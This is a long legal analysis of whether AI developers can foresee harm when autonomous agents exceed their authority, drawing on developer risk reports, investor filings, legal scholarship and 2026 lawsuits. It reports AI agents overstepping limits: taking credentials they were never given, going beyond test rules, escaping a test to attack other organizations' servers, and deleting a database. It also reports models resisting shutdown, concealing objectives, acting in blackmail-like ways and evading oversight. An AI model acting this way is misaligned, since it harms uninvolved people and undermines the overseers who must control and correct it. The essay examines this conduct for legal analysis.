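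The frameworks are weaker evidence than the system cards. A company that lists a danger it intends to test for can answer that careful companies do this and that the tests found nothing, but it cannot say so about something its own model has already done. The best evidence for a plaintiff is a report on the model that caused the harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) comes close for Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs of a British government test, the model went beyond what the test allowed, and its actions affected real people and organizations. Anthropic would still point out that the testers had switched off the cybersecurity safeguards that it puts on models for general release.

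### Reports that judge the risk low

Anthropic also publishes reports on how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded for the company that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of its models contributing substantially to one through misaligned actions, meaning actions contrary to what the developer intended. The full version, Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), states that its main draft was complete by August 20, so the company knew of this risk at least two months before the public did.

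In February 2026 Anthropic listed "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation", in which a model copies itself out of the company's control, among the ways its models could do great harm. In its report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the overall risk very low but higher than for earlier models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, judged the expected harm from known misalignment to be low.

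A developer would use such reports to show that it took care, and a plaintiff would use them to show that it knew of the danger. Both could be right, because a company can know about a danger, test for it properly and reasonably conclude that it is small. But these reports assess the risk that a model contributes to a catastrophe, which can be tiny even if agents quite often take credentials they should not have. A finding that catastrophe is unlikely is therefore poor evidence that the developer thought an injury like the patient's was unlikely. The reports still show that the developer knew about the behavior, which can cause harm on any scale.

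Anthropic's August report also lists reasons its conclusions might be wrong. The company's models might be better at evading oversight or recognize tests more often than it believed, and their behavior might change suddenly as they grew. A developer that relied on its low estimate without following up on these limitations would be in much the same position as the manufacturers in *Borel*, who relied on a reassuring survey that included reasons it might have missed the disease.

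*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, identifies Anthropic's claim that its models are unlikely to be able to undermine oversight secretly as the weak point in its argument. Much of the rest of the argument treats the lack of observed misbehavior as evidence that misbehavior is rare, which works only if that claim is true. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra writes more generally that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests may just mean that training taught the models to pass them.

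METR has mostly accepted Anthropic's conclusions but criticized the support for them. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review and did neither. They saw only the company's internal report, not the underlying data.

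Two other METR reviews dealt with a separate danger, that AI might greatly speed up AI research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 report, argued that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report, agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Neither review is evidence about self-preserving or resource-seeking behavior, but a plaintiff could use them to question how reliably Anthropic judges its own risks.

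Once Anthropic had received these criticisms, it knew about the weaknesses METR had identified, and a jury deciding whether it was negligent would want to know how it responded. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of whether agents inside AI companies might start operating outside the companies' control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part, so by March 2026 none of them could plausibly claim never to have considered the possibility.

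The most damaging passages may be those about human mistakes. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reviews several lapses that Anthropic disclosed in August, including one in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. That disclosure helps to prove breach, whereas statements about what a model might do mostly help to prove foreseeability.

### Warnings to investors

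On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US companies must file before they first sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors about self-preserving behaviors by name. The company wrote that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". It also warned that misaligned behavior inside the company could lead to models operating outside its intended controls, and that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives.

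An earlier draft was more specific about the past. *Claude maker warns that advanced AI could be a 'catastrophic' threat* (Keverenge, 2026), citing a Reuters report of September 29, reports that Anthropic told investors that models had already resisted shutdown, hidden information and acted in ways resembling blackmail. Saying that these things have happened, rather than that they could, matters in court. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), the federal appeals court for California and other western states held that a company can mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. An admission that something has happened is also more useful to a negligence plaintiff than a warning that it might.

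The developer's lawyers would reply that companies write risk factors to protect themselves. A company faces liability to investors for leaving out an important risk and very little for including a remote one, so its lawyers include everything. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts Anthropic's risk factors at 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's filing. A jury could reasonably give little weight to one sentence in a list that long. But the newsletter The State of AI observes that for years Anthropic could discuss these dangers as marketing, whereas in a prospectus it makes legal representations to people deciding whether to buy shares.

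Mowshowitz, by contrast, argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic played the danger down "quite a lot" in the filing to sound like a normal company. If he is right, employees' messages to one another would be more revealing than the filing. The filing also came too late to give notice of the danger before an agent's release in June 2026, though it would count against a developer that kept supplying the agent that winter.

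### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported on 28 September 2026. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive than OpenAI wanted and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorized.

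This is the best example of a developer acting on what its tests found, and it would help OpenAI show that it takes such results seriously. It also created new evidence against the company, because OpenAI now knows that its current methods can produce a model that exceeds its authority, that its tests can detect this before release, and that it can delay a release. OpenAI released the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If an agent running on GPT-6.2 took a stranger's credential, the injured person's lawyers would want to see both models' results on the same tests.

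### Using the documents in a US court

The hearsay rule normally prevents a party from proving a fact with something a person wrote or said outside court. Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a plaintiff use the defendant's own statements for this purpose, including those its employees made about matters within their jobs. A system card easily qualifies, and so would most messages between safety researchers at work.

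Judges can still exclude such a statement if it would inflame the jury more than inform it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) mentions that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the probability that AI could kill humans within the next decade above 10 percent. That estimate would frighten jurors without helping them judge whether an agent might use a stray credential.

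METR's reviews do not qualify as Anthropic's statements, so the patient could not use them under this rule to prove that the company's monitoring was weak. The patient could still use them to show that the company had received the criticism. The developer cannot use the rule to introduce its own reassuring statements. But if the patient's lawyer reads out a passage on self-exfiltration, Rule 106 lets the developer insist on adding whatever else in the report fairness requires, probably including the words "very low."

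Rule 407 covers only safety improvements made after the injury, so someone hurt in December 2026 could use as evidence changes a developer made that September. Several federal courts also distinguish repairs from investigations. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters Textron* (1986), an appeals court allowed evidence of tests a manufacturer ran after a crash. By that reasoning, a person injured in one of Anthropic's four incidents could probably use the company's later account of what went wrong, but could not use its improved isolation to prove negligence.

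Unpublished documents are likely to matter more than published ones, and the patient would get them through discovery, when each side must hand over relevant material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. The company wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. In a lawsuit, confidentiality would not usually be enough to keep relevant evidence from the other side, because a judge can order the company to produce it and restrict who sees it.

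Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications with lawyers made to get legal advice. The Supreme Court held in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981) that it does not protect the underlying facts, so a company cannot hide a test result by telling its lawyers about it. A separate rule protects documents that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach. The bank's lawyers had arranged for the report, but the court found that the bank would have needed a similar one anyway. AI developers test models and investigate incidents as part of their ordinary business, so most of their reports would be hard to protect. A company that shows a privileged analysis to an outside evaluator will usually lose the privilege.

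### Whether developers gain by not looking

Under these rules, a developer that tests its agents creates evidence for the people who may later sue it. This is the core of what Rane calls the foreseeability paradox, in which the companies best placed to predict harmful AI behavior have the least incentive to try. Rane would change this incentive by reversing the burden of proof, as courts sometimes do when the defendant controlled whatever caused the injury.

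Rane proposes that courts start from two presumptions:

- AI behavior differs fundamentally from human behavior and is harder to predict.
- Companies should not use AI where its decisions have a significant chance of harming people.

Developers and deployers could rebut either one with evidence. Rane suggests four grounds:

- The developer published a full analysis of how the model behaves, including how it fails.
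- Independent testers tried the model on a representative sample of its real uses.
- Outsiders could check the data and code behind those tests, under restricted access if necessary.
- Someone reviewed the model again before the company put it to a new use.

A court would also need to know whether the developer had removed embarrassing examples from its results, and whether a person could override the model. Rane also proposes that regulators presume users will wrongly assume AI has human-like understanding, and suggests that developers who are unusually open about dangers might receive legal protection in return.

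The proposal fits the clinic case imperfectly. Nobody would have presumed that clearing a shipping company's computing backlog was a dangerous use, so the presumption about harmful uses would not apply. The presumption of unpredictability would apply, but it describes the risk about as broadly as the trial judge in *Doughty* did. A developer could also help its case by publishing a complete and accurate account of an agent that takes credentials in 5 percent of difficult tasks, even though that account would not help a patient who had never heard of the agent.

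OpenAI and Anthropic had been disclosing tests of how their systems could go wrong for years, so Rane's article is wrong to state that the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not publicly reveal any such testing. It is fair to complain that the companies choose most of the tests and that outsiders can seldom check the data. Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as voluntary and revised it five times between February and July 2026.

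In an ordinary negligence claim, a duty to test like the one in *Borel* already removes much of the benefit a developer gets from not testing. It is also easier to prove what proper tests would have shown with AI than with most products, because a court can order the developer to let the patient's expert test a copy of the same model using methods that researchers have published. This works only if the developer kept the model and the expert can recreate the agent's tools and instructions.

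Not knowing about a danger helps a defendant more when the plaintiff wants punitive damages, which are meant to punish and are added to the victim's compensation. California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes a conscious disregard for people's safety. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), Ford's own crash tests had shown that the Pinto's fuel tank was vulnerable in rear collisions, and Ford sold the car without fixing the problem. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. Ford would have had a better defense against punitive damages if it had never run the tests.

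In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court treated a defendant as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. A developer that canceled a shutdown test because earlier models had failed it might meet this standard, known as willful blindness. A developer that never got around to testing would not. Neither would one that tested only situations in which it expected good results, unless the plaintiff could prove that it chose them to avoid discovering bad ones.

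Disclosure laws narrow the gap further. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, which Rane mentions as a model, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They must also report certain incidents to the state, including loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury. The law makes it difficult for a large developer to skip testing, but leaves it largely free to choose which tests to run. The law defines catastrophic risk as involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, so a developer could comply without testing for the smaller failure in the clinic case.

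### Whether liability has changed what laboratories test or publish

There is no public evidence that fear of lawsuits has led a major AI laboratory to cancel a safety test or suppress a result, and no good evidence that it has led one to test more. The theory predicts both effects, since a developer can reduce its liability by finding and fixing faults or by avoiding a written record of them.

The companies' publications are mild evidence against a large chilling effect. OpenAI kept adding to its list of incidents while it was a defendant in several lawsuits. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts that the company found the last of its four incidents while assembling transcripts for METR. Anthropic disclosed that incident along with the results of a much wider search. Mowshowitz thought the August risk report contained alarming facts that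 the company had no obligation to reveal. Cotra notes that both companies also reported slowing some training to improve safety. None of this shows that the companies acted because of liability. Reputation, regulation and employees' convictions could explain their actions equally well, and a test that a company decided not to run would leave no public trace.

Judges have been skeptical of the chilling argument in other industries. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), an injured crew member asked for records of a cruise line's safety committee meetings, and the company claimed a privilege for self-criticism. The federal appeals court refused to recognize one for routine safety reviews, because companies have strong reasons to conduct them anyway, including avoiding lawsuits. Congress has been more sympathetic in aviation, where federal law bars the use of government accident investigators'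 reports in suits for damages, but the airline's own records remain open to discovery.

Anthropic takes its legal exposure seriously. According to Nolan, it warned investors that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company that expects to pay for such harm itself has more reason to prevent it, and also to be careful about what its employees write down. Internal emails about why a company dropped or narrowed a test would show which motive was behind the decision, and a plaintiff could request them in discovery.

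## Legal scholars on whether AI autonomy defeats foreseeability

Theory, experiments, incidents and developers' own documents all give reasons to expect that some agents will exceed their authority. Some legal scholars nevertheless argue that the foreseeability test may not work for AI, because nobody can predict what a system will do if nobody understands how it makes decisions. If they are right, a developer could accept all the published research and still argue that the patient's injury was unforeseeable.

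### The black-box argument

Bathaee's 2018 paper, *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, makes the best-known legal argument about black boxes, systems whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose reasoning they cannot follow. Bathaee noted that an AI system may find a pattern hidden in enormous amounts of data, act faster than any person could, or rely on relationships among too many variables for anyone to picture. Even simple trading algorithms had already contributed to sudden market crashes that were very hard to predict. Bathaee concluded that if a system's creator cannot foresee its effects, "a reasonable person cannot either".

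The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A developer is liable in negligence only for harm that a reasonable person in its position could have foreseen.
2. The developer of a black-box system cannot predict what the system will do.
3. A reasonable person could not foresee what the system's own developer cannot predict.
4. Harm that the system causes is therefore unforeseeable, and the developer is not liable for it.

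In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Scherer (2016) argued that if a system keeps learning after its sale, its behavior depends partly on experiences that its designer does not control. A court might then treat that behavior as a superseding cause, the American term for an intervening act that ends the defendant's liability. The law professor Ryan Calo, writing about robots in 2015, thought that useful systems would sometimes surprise everyone involved and that courts might need a test other than foreseeability. Huberman has raised the concern that machine learning could make it impossible to trace harm to carelessness by a designer, manufacturer or user.

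According to Abungu's summary, Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland extend the argument to breach. They argue that if nobody can predict all the ways a system might cause harm, nobody can know which tests or safeguards would be enough. The 2026 experiments count against this for instrumental behavior. In one, reminding agents of the policy reduced their rule-breaking, as did giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck. Neither measure required understanding the agents' internal workings.

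Bathaee still wanted developers to face liability. The article proposes a legal test based on how transparent the system is and how closely a person supervises it. Someone who blindly follows a system they cannot understand might be liable for that reason alone. If the system acts by itself, its user or creator would be liable for careless testing or deployment. In the riskiest settings, such as surgery or a highly interconnected market, they would be liable even if they had been careful, because they chose to use a system they could not predict. If a developer relied on the black-box argument in court, a plaintiff could cite the rest of the article against it.

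### Why the kind of harm may be enough

The second premise of the black-box argument is most convincing when "predict" means predicting exactly what a system will do. The first premise does not require exact prediction, because under negligence law generally only the kind of harm must be foreseeable. A bus company can foresee crashes even though it cannot say which of its drivers will crash next year. The third premise is also doubtful because the standard is objective. A developer that barely tested its agent may be unable to predict what a reasonable developer would have discovered.

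Herbosch makes the first of these points in reply to Bathaee, and accuses some legal writers of treating existing systems as if they had the abilities of a far more general intelligence. Anyone who uses an AI system knows that it will sometimes make mistakes, and usually knows what can result, such as a wrong diagnosis or a car crash. Herbosch therefore focuses on the decision to rely on the system, which can be careless in the same way that a doctor can be careless in choosing a treatment that isn't certain to work.

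Herbosch develops this reply mainly for deployers, and only for what the article calls weak AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks. The harm such a system might do is fairly obvious from its task. Herbosch concedes that more autonomous systems could make even the category of harm unpredictable. The agent in the clinic case is closer to those systems, because nothing about clearing a shipping company's backlog suggests an injury to a medical patient. To show that the injury was foreseeable, the patient would have to rely on what people knew about how agents behave, as well as on this agent's purpose.

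Herbosch thinks factual cause is harder to prove. Even a well-trained agent sometimes makes harmful mistakes, so a victim may be unable to show that better training would have prevented this one. Herbosch suggests that courts could shift the burden of proof to developers and deployers, as the European Commission once proposed. The patient could avoid much of this problem by basing the claim on the agent's access instead of its training, because an agent without access to the credential could not have used it to take the capacity.

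Kowert (2017), in *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, describes Scherer's point about superseding causes but argues that it would seldom protect developers. Most US courts now treat an intervening act as an ordinary foreseeability problem. In *Derdiarian v. Felix* (1980), a driver who had skipped his epilepsy medication had a seizure and crashed into a construction site, knocking a worker into a vat of boiling liquid. New York's highest court let the jury decide whether the contractor should have protected the site better, because the exact course of the accident did not have to be foreseeable. Kowert thinks a developer's claim that nobody could anticipate its software's precise reaction is "likely to fail" for the same reason. It is therefore misleading for Abungu to list Kowert among the scholars who share Bathaee's doubts.

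Most of Kowert's own examples are about people misusing AI, such as a driver who swerves at a self-driving car for fun. The clinic case is closer to an example Kowert quotes from Judge Richard Posner, who wrote in 2001 that a zoo whose tiger escapes and mauls people cannot avoid liability by calling the tiger a superseding cause. The same goes for a developer that was careless in containing its agent.

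Kowert also describes a change in how US courts decide proximate cause that could matter a great deal to the patient. Under an older approach, the risk of the particular harm had to be enough by itself to make the defendant's conduct careless. Under what Kowert considers the modern trend, the harm only has to be one of the risks that together made the conduct careless. The chance that an agent would delay medical treatment might be too small to require limits on its credentials. But the patient could add the chances of lost files, stolen data and outages, and the combined risk could easily justify the limits.

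Scherer and Kowert both wrote about software that keeps learning from its owner. The language models behind most current agents usually finish training before release, although an agent may keep notes between tasks. The developer can therefore test essentially the same model that its customers will use. This weakens Kowert's comparison of new AI software to a child's brain, which will be shaped by experience.

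The law professor Gabriel Weil takes a position between these views. Abungu reports that Weil wants courts to interpret foreseeability broadly when deciding proximate cause, so that a developer is liable if it could have anticipated the general risk. But Weil also expects uncertainty about complex alignment failures, in which a system acts against its developer's intentions in ways that are hard to anticipate. Instrumental behavior can be a failure of this kind, so developers could cite even Weil, who favors broad liability, to argue that they couldn't have foreseen it.

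### Unpredictability as a design choice

Abungu answers the black-box argument differently, arguing that developers chose to make their systems unpredictable. This argument builds on work by Andrew Selbst and two colleagues about abstraction, the practice of defining a component by its inputs and outputs. In their example, an engineer designing a coffee machine specifies water and beans as the inputs and coffee as the output, and leaves the sourcing of the beans to someone else. Selbst and his colleagues argue that such boundaries also imply who is responsible for what.

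Abungu argues that AI developers who gain from "abstraction choices" should not be able to use the resulting unpredictability as a defense. One such choice is to prefer neural networks, because they are more accurate, over simpler models whose reasoning people can follow, such as decision trees. Developers also often specify a reward and let the system work out how to earn it, instead of writing rules for each decision.

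Abungu considers three replies that a developer might make:

- Unpredictability comes from the technology itself. Abungu finds this persuasive up to a point, but answers that continuing to build such systems despite known risks is still a choice.
- AI companies spend heavily on research into how their models work. Abungu regards this mostly as an attempt to repair a problem that the companies created by putting performance first.
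- The whole industry builds AI this way. Courts have often held that a common practice can still be careless.

The reply about the technology itself is stronger than Abungu allows. Nobody knows how to build a general-purpose agent out of decision trees, so a developer's choice is whether to offer such an agent at all. Abungu nearly concedes this by describing the risks as inseparable from the benefits. The remaining argument is that it is fair for whoever profits from an unpredictable product to pay for the harm it does. This argument is respectable, but people usually make it for strict liability, where foreseeability matters much less.

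The reply about research may also become less useful to developers if large models become easier to understand, because courts may then expect developers to know more about them. Abungu notes that researchers have worked out how some small neural networks operate, but large ones remain very hard to interpret, partly because a single artificial neuron often represents several unrelated concepts.

In the clinic case, the most important design choices were what the agent could connect to, which credentials it could use, and whether it could interfere with a scheduled stop. These had little to do with opacity, and the patient's lawyers could criticize all of them without having to persuade anyone that using a neural network was questionable.

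### Abungu's proposal

Abungu's proposal has three parts. Courts would keep existing rules that already work well for injured people. They would replace detailed inquiries into duty with broad categories of harm. Juries would go on deciding breach and proximate cause from the facts of each case. The changes would depend on how a state's courts now decide whether a duty exists:

| How courts treat foreseeability when deciding duty | Example | What Abungu would change |
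|---|---|---|
| They effectively presume it in every case | Oregon | Nothing |
| They presume a duty but allow exceptions on policy grounds | Iowa, Nebraska | Allow exceptions only in extraordinary cases, such as serious threats to national security |
| They examine the facts of the particular case | New York | Accept as foreseeable any personal injury resulting from misuse, misalignment or malfunction of the developer's agent |

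The change would help the patient most in a state like New York, where a judge might currently dismiss the claim early. Under Abungu's rule, the patient would only have to allege a personal injury caused by a misaligned agent, without tracing the injury to a particular design choice. The developer could still argue to the jury that it had taken reasonable care or that the chain of events was too unexpected.

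The tort scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object to removing foreseeability from duty, arguing that liability for unforeseeable harm is unlikely to make anyone more careful because people cannot guard against what they cannot anticipate. Abungu answers that foreseeability would still matter at the later stages, and that compensating injured people is worthwhile even when it prevents no harm. The first answer is stronger. A developer would still win if the harm was truly unforeseeable, but only in front of a jury and after the patient's lawyers had seen its test records.

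Abungu also answers two objections, that the change would unsettle the law and that it would discourage innovation, by pointing out how narrow it is. It covers only US negligence law, personal injuries, and agents that carry out many steps with little or no human oversight. The server company and the clinic would gain nothing from it. It would also be less useful in England, where a judge usually decides duty after hearing all the evidence.

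### Borrowing from the law of agency

A court could avoid some of these problems by treating an AI agent like an employee. Employers generally have to pay for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer could not have predicted them. Bathaee traces this rule to the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who wrote that a tavern keeper was liable if a servant sold a customer bad wine, because the servant was acting on a general command to sell wine. The US Supreme Court noted in 1998 that the modern rule covers employees who act to further the employer's business, however misguided their purpose.

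Instrumental behavior would fit this rule well, although none of these scholars makes the point. The agent in the clinic case took the capacity because it would help clear the backlog, which was the job it had been given. But the rule would mainly help the patient against the shipping company, which gave the agent its task. Bathaee would apply it to a system's user or creator, and only in dangerous settings. Herbosch notes that current law treats AI systems as tools and thinks it is a mistake to apply this kind of liability to them.

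Employers can also be liable for carelessness in hiring or supervising someone. This rule still requires foreseeability, because liability depends on what the employer knew or should have known about that person. A shop owner who gives the keys to someone with several convictions for theft cannot claim that a later theft was unforeseeable. Bathaee prefers this approach for autonomous systems in less dangerous settings. For an AI agent, the developer's own test results would be evidence of what the developer knew or should have known.

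In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt uses agency law mainly to explain what can go wrong with AI agents. He observes that, like human agents, they may know things their principals do not and have discretion over how to do their work. But he doubts that the usual remedies, such as monitoring and incentives, will work on systems that make decisions very quickly and in ways people cannot interpret. His argument would help a shipping company defend its failure to notice what its agent was doing, but would weaken the defense of a developer that had left all the supervision to its customers.

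Another recent proposal would have courts examine an agent's observable features after an accident. Its pursuit of goals would stand in for intent, its ability to predict events for foresight, and its safety design for the standard of care. But negligence depends on what the developer could have foreseen. If the agent's logs showed that it had predicted the accident, this would suggest that better testing might have revealed the danger, but it would not prove that anyone at the company knew.

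### Whether "expect the unexpected" proves too much

The most serious objection to the broader replies to the black-box argument is that they could make every surprise foreseeable. A developer that knows its systems are unpredictable can foresee that they will do something unexpected, and if that were enough, the foreseeability requirement would exclude nothing. Abungu's category for duty is open to this objection, since misuse, misalignment and malfunction cover almost every way an agent could hurt someone. Lord Justice Diplock rejected a similarly broad description of the risk in *Doughty*.

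Knowing that something is unpredictable can be a good reason to take precautions. A person who takes in a stray dog keeps it on a leash before finding out what makes it bite. Similarly, without knowing how an agent might misbehave, a developer can restrict its access, monitor it and make sure that people can stop it. Leaving out these precautions could be careless even if nobody had predicted any particular problem. Choi's view that a developer may be responsible for releasing a volatile system without proper controls seems to rest on this kind of reasoning.

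Remoteness would still limit the developer's liability to the kinds of harm that made the missing precautions necessary. Suppose the agent's activity sets off an alarm at the server company, and an engineer hurrying downstairs to respond falls and breaks a leg. That is a personal injury caused by a misaligned agent, so it would satisfy Abungu's test for duty. But the claim would probably fail on proximate cause, because the risk of such a fall is not a reason to restrict an agent's credentials. The patient has a better claim because preventing outages is one of the main reasons to keep an agent off other companies' servers.

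An AI system's tendency to behave unexpectedly therefore makes some harms foreseeable, mainly those that ordinary containment would have prevented. Evidence of this tendency helps a plaintiff much less if the developer took sensible precautions and was still surprised by what the system did.

### Behavior that researchers named in advance

The black-box argument is weakest against behavior that researchers predicted before the systems existed. Omohundro and Bostrom reasoned from what would be useful to almost any system with a goal, so they did not need to look inside a neural network. Someone watching a strong chess program play a beginner can predict that it will win without being able to predict any of its moves. Similarly, a developer can expect an opaque agent to look for more access when it runs short, even though its next action may be just as hard to predict. Later experiments measured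 how often agents do this and in what circumstances.

This is an inference from the safety research, because the legal scholars hardly discuss instrumental behavior. Abungu mentions power-seeking in one sentence, about language models playing text adventures. Herbosch comes closest, but with an example of reward gaming, in which a robot vacuum cleaner throws out dust so that it can collect it again. Bathaee writes about securities trading, house valuations and criminal sentencing. The patient could not cite any of these scholars as authority that developers can foresee unauthorized access, nor could a developer fairly cite Bathaee for the opposite view.

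Relying on the researchers' prediction could hurt other plaintiffs. If courts treat instrumental behavior as foreseeable because researchers predicted it, developers will argue that behavior nobody predicted was unforeseeable. In the PocketOS case, the agent was seeking resources when it took the access token, but deleting the database was apparently just a bad guess. Someone harmed by the deletion would have to argue that the risk of destructive mistakes is one reason to keep agents from using access they were never given.

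## The 2026 lawsuits over rogue agents and California's statute on AI autonomy

Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which took effect in January 2026, rejects the simplest version of the black-box argument, in which a company blames its machine. That autumn, the state's attorney general and several nonprofits sued OpenAI over agents that had attacked other people's computers. One of the suits also named OpenAI's main competitors. In early December, the suits were all less than ten weeks old and none had reached trial, so almost everything in them is still allegation.

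### What section 1714.46 forbids and preserves

Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* defines AI as a machine-based system, with varying levels of autonomy, that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The agent in the clinic case easily meets this definition. A defendant that "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule therefore applies to both the developer and the shipping company.

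Under the statute, as reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant can still present any other affirmative defense, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and evidence that another person or entity was partly at fault. Legislators seem to have added these protections late. An early California Assembly analysis summarizes the bill as a definition and a ban, without mentioning them. The Assembly passed the bill by 70 votes to 1 in May 2025, and according to a later California Legislature analysis, senators amended it on 2 September to clarify which defenses and evidence remained.

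The wording is slightly odd because a defendant normally has to prove an affirmative defense, whereas the plaintiff has to prove foreseeability in a negligence claim. But it would make little sense to let a developer use this evidence for an affirmative defense and not to deny foreseeability, so courts will probably allow both.

A law firm's commentary, JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*, calls the ban "narrow but targeted". In the clinic case it would sort the developer's arguments roughly like this:

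- The agent decided to take the credential by itself, so the developer is not responsible: forbidden.
- No reasonable developer would have expected this behavior when the agent was released: allowed.
- The shipping company ignored the developer's instructions, or the server company left its credential unprotected: allowed.

An argument that the agent's conduct was a superseding cause is harder to classify. In California, an intervening act generally ends the defendant's liability only if it was highly unusual or extraordinary, and so not reasonably foreseeable. The developer would present the argument as evidence about causation, while the patient would call it the forbidden defense reworded. A sensible way to tell the two apart is to imagine that a faulty valve had done the damage. If the developer could have argued that the valve's failure was extraordinary, it can argue the same about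 its agent's conduct, but the fact that the agent made a choice should not help its case.

California's rule on shared fault could affect how much the patient receives, because each defendant pays for pain and suffering only in proportion to its own share of the blame. If a jury could assign 40 percent of the blame to the agent, nobody would pay that 40 percent. An agent is probably not a "person or entity" for this purpose, and blaming it would let defendants use the forbidden defense to reduce what they owe.

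Section 1714.46 does not create a duty of care, presume that AI harm is foreseeable, or make the developer prove that it wasn't. On duty, *Cabral v. Ralphs* (2011) would help the patient more. In that case, the California Supreme Court held that judges should decide duty based on the general category of conduct, not the details of one accident. The patient would still need evidence that agents were known to take access they had not been given. If anything, the statute makes that evidence more important, because foreseeability is now one of the main arguments a developer has left.

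### The attorney general's case against OpenAI

In August, within weeks of the Hugging Face intrusion, a coalition of 15 states held OpenAI responsible and promised decisive action in the Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* said the company had "released" an experimental model. That word is misleading because the agents escaped from an internal test, and the difference would matter in a product-liability claim.

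California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco on 16 November, accusing OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the BBC thought this was the first suit by a US state over the incident. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes Bonta at a press conference rejecting the idea that "we can pass off the blame to machines", and section 1714.46 is based on the same rejection.

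Foreseeability appears in the second paragraph of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in an environment they could break out of, without proper oversight. It supports this with several further allegations:

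- OpenAI knew that its models behave unpredictably and can take destructive, deceptive and adversarial actions to complete their tasks.
- It deliberately left out or removed safeguards during testing, while assuring the public that it kept strict control.
- In the weeks before the attack, it "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources.
- It had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.
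- It admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing.

The allegation about the models' behavior matters most here. It describes instrumental behavior without using the term, since the models allegedly do these things to finish a task. It also combines two claims that are incompatible under Bathaee's argument: that the models are unpredictable and that the attack was foreseeable. The state can consistently allege both if only the kind of event had to be foreseeable.

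The allegation that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the signs leaves open whether the company had actual or only constructive knowledge of them.

The state does not allege that all 80 losses of control came before July, so they cannot simply be counted as 80 warnings. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state lists earlier cases at RubyGems, which distributes software packages, at a German website called DseWiki, and at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. But the state also says that OpenAI and others have identified similar attacks since the Hugging Face intrusion. If an attack happened in June but was discovered in September, it would show what better monitoring might have found by July, but not what OpenAI knew by then.

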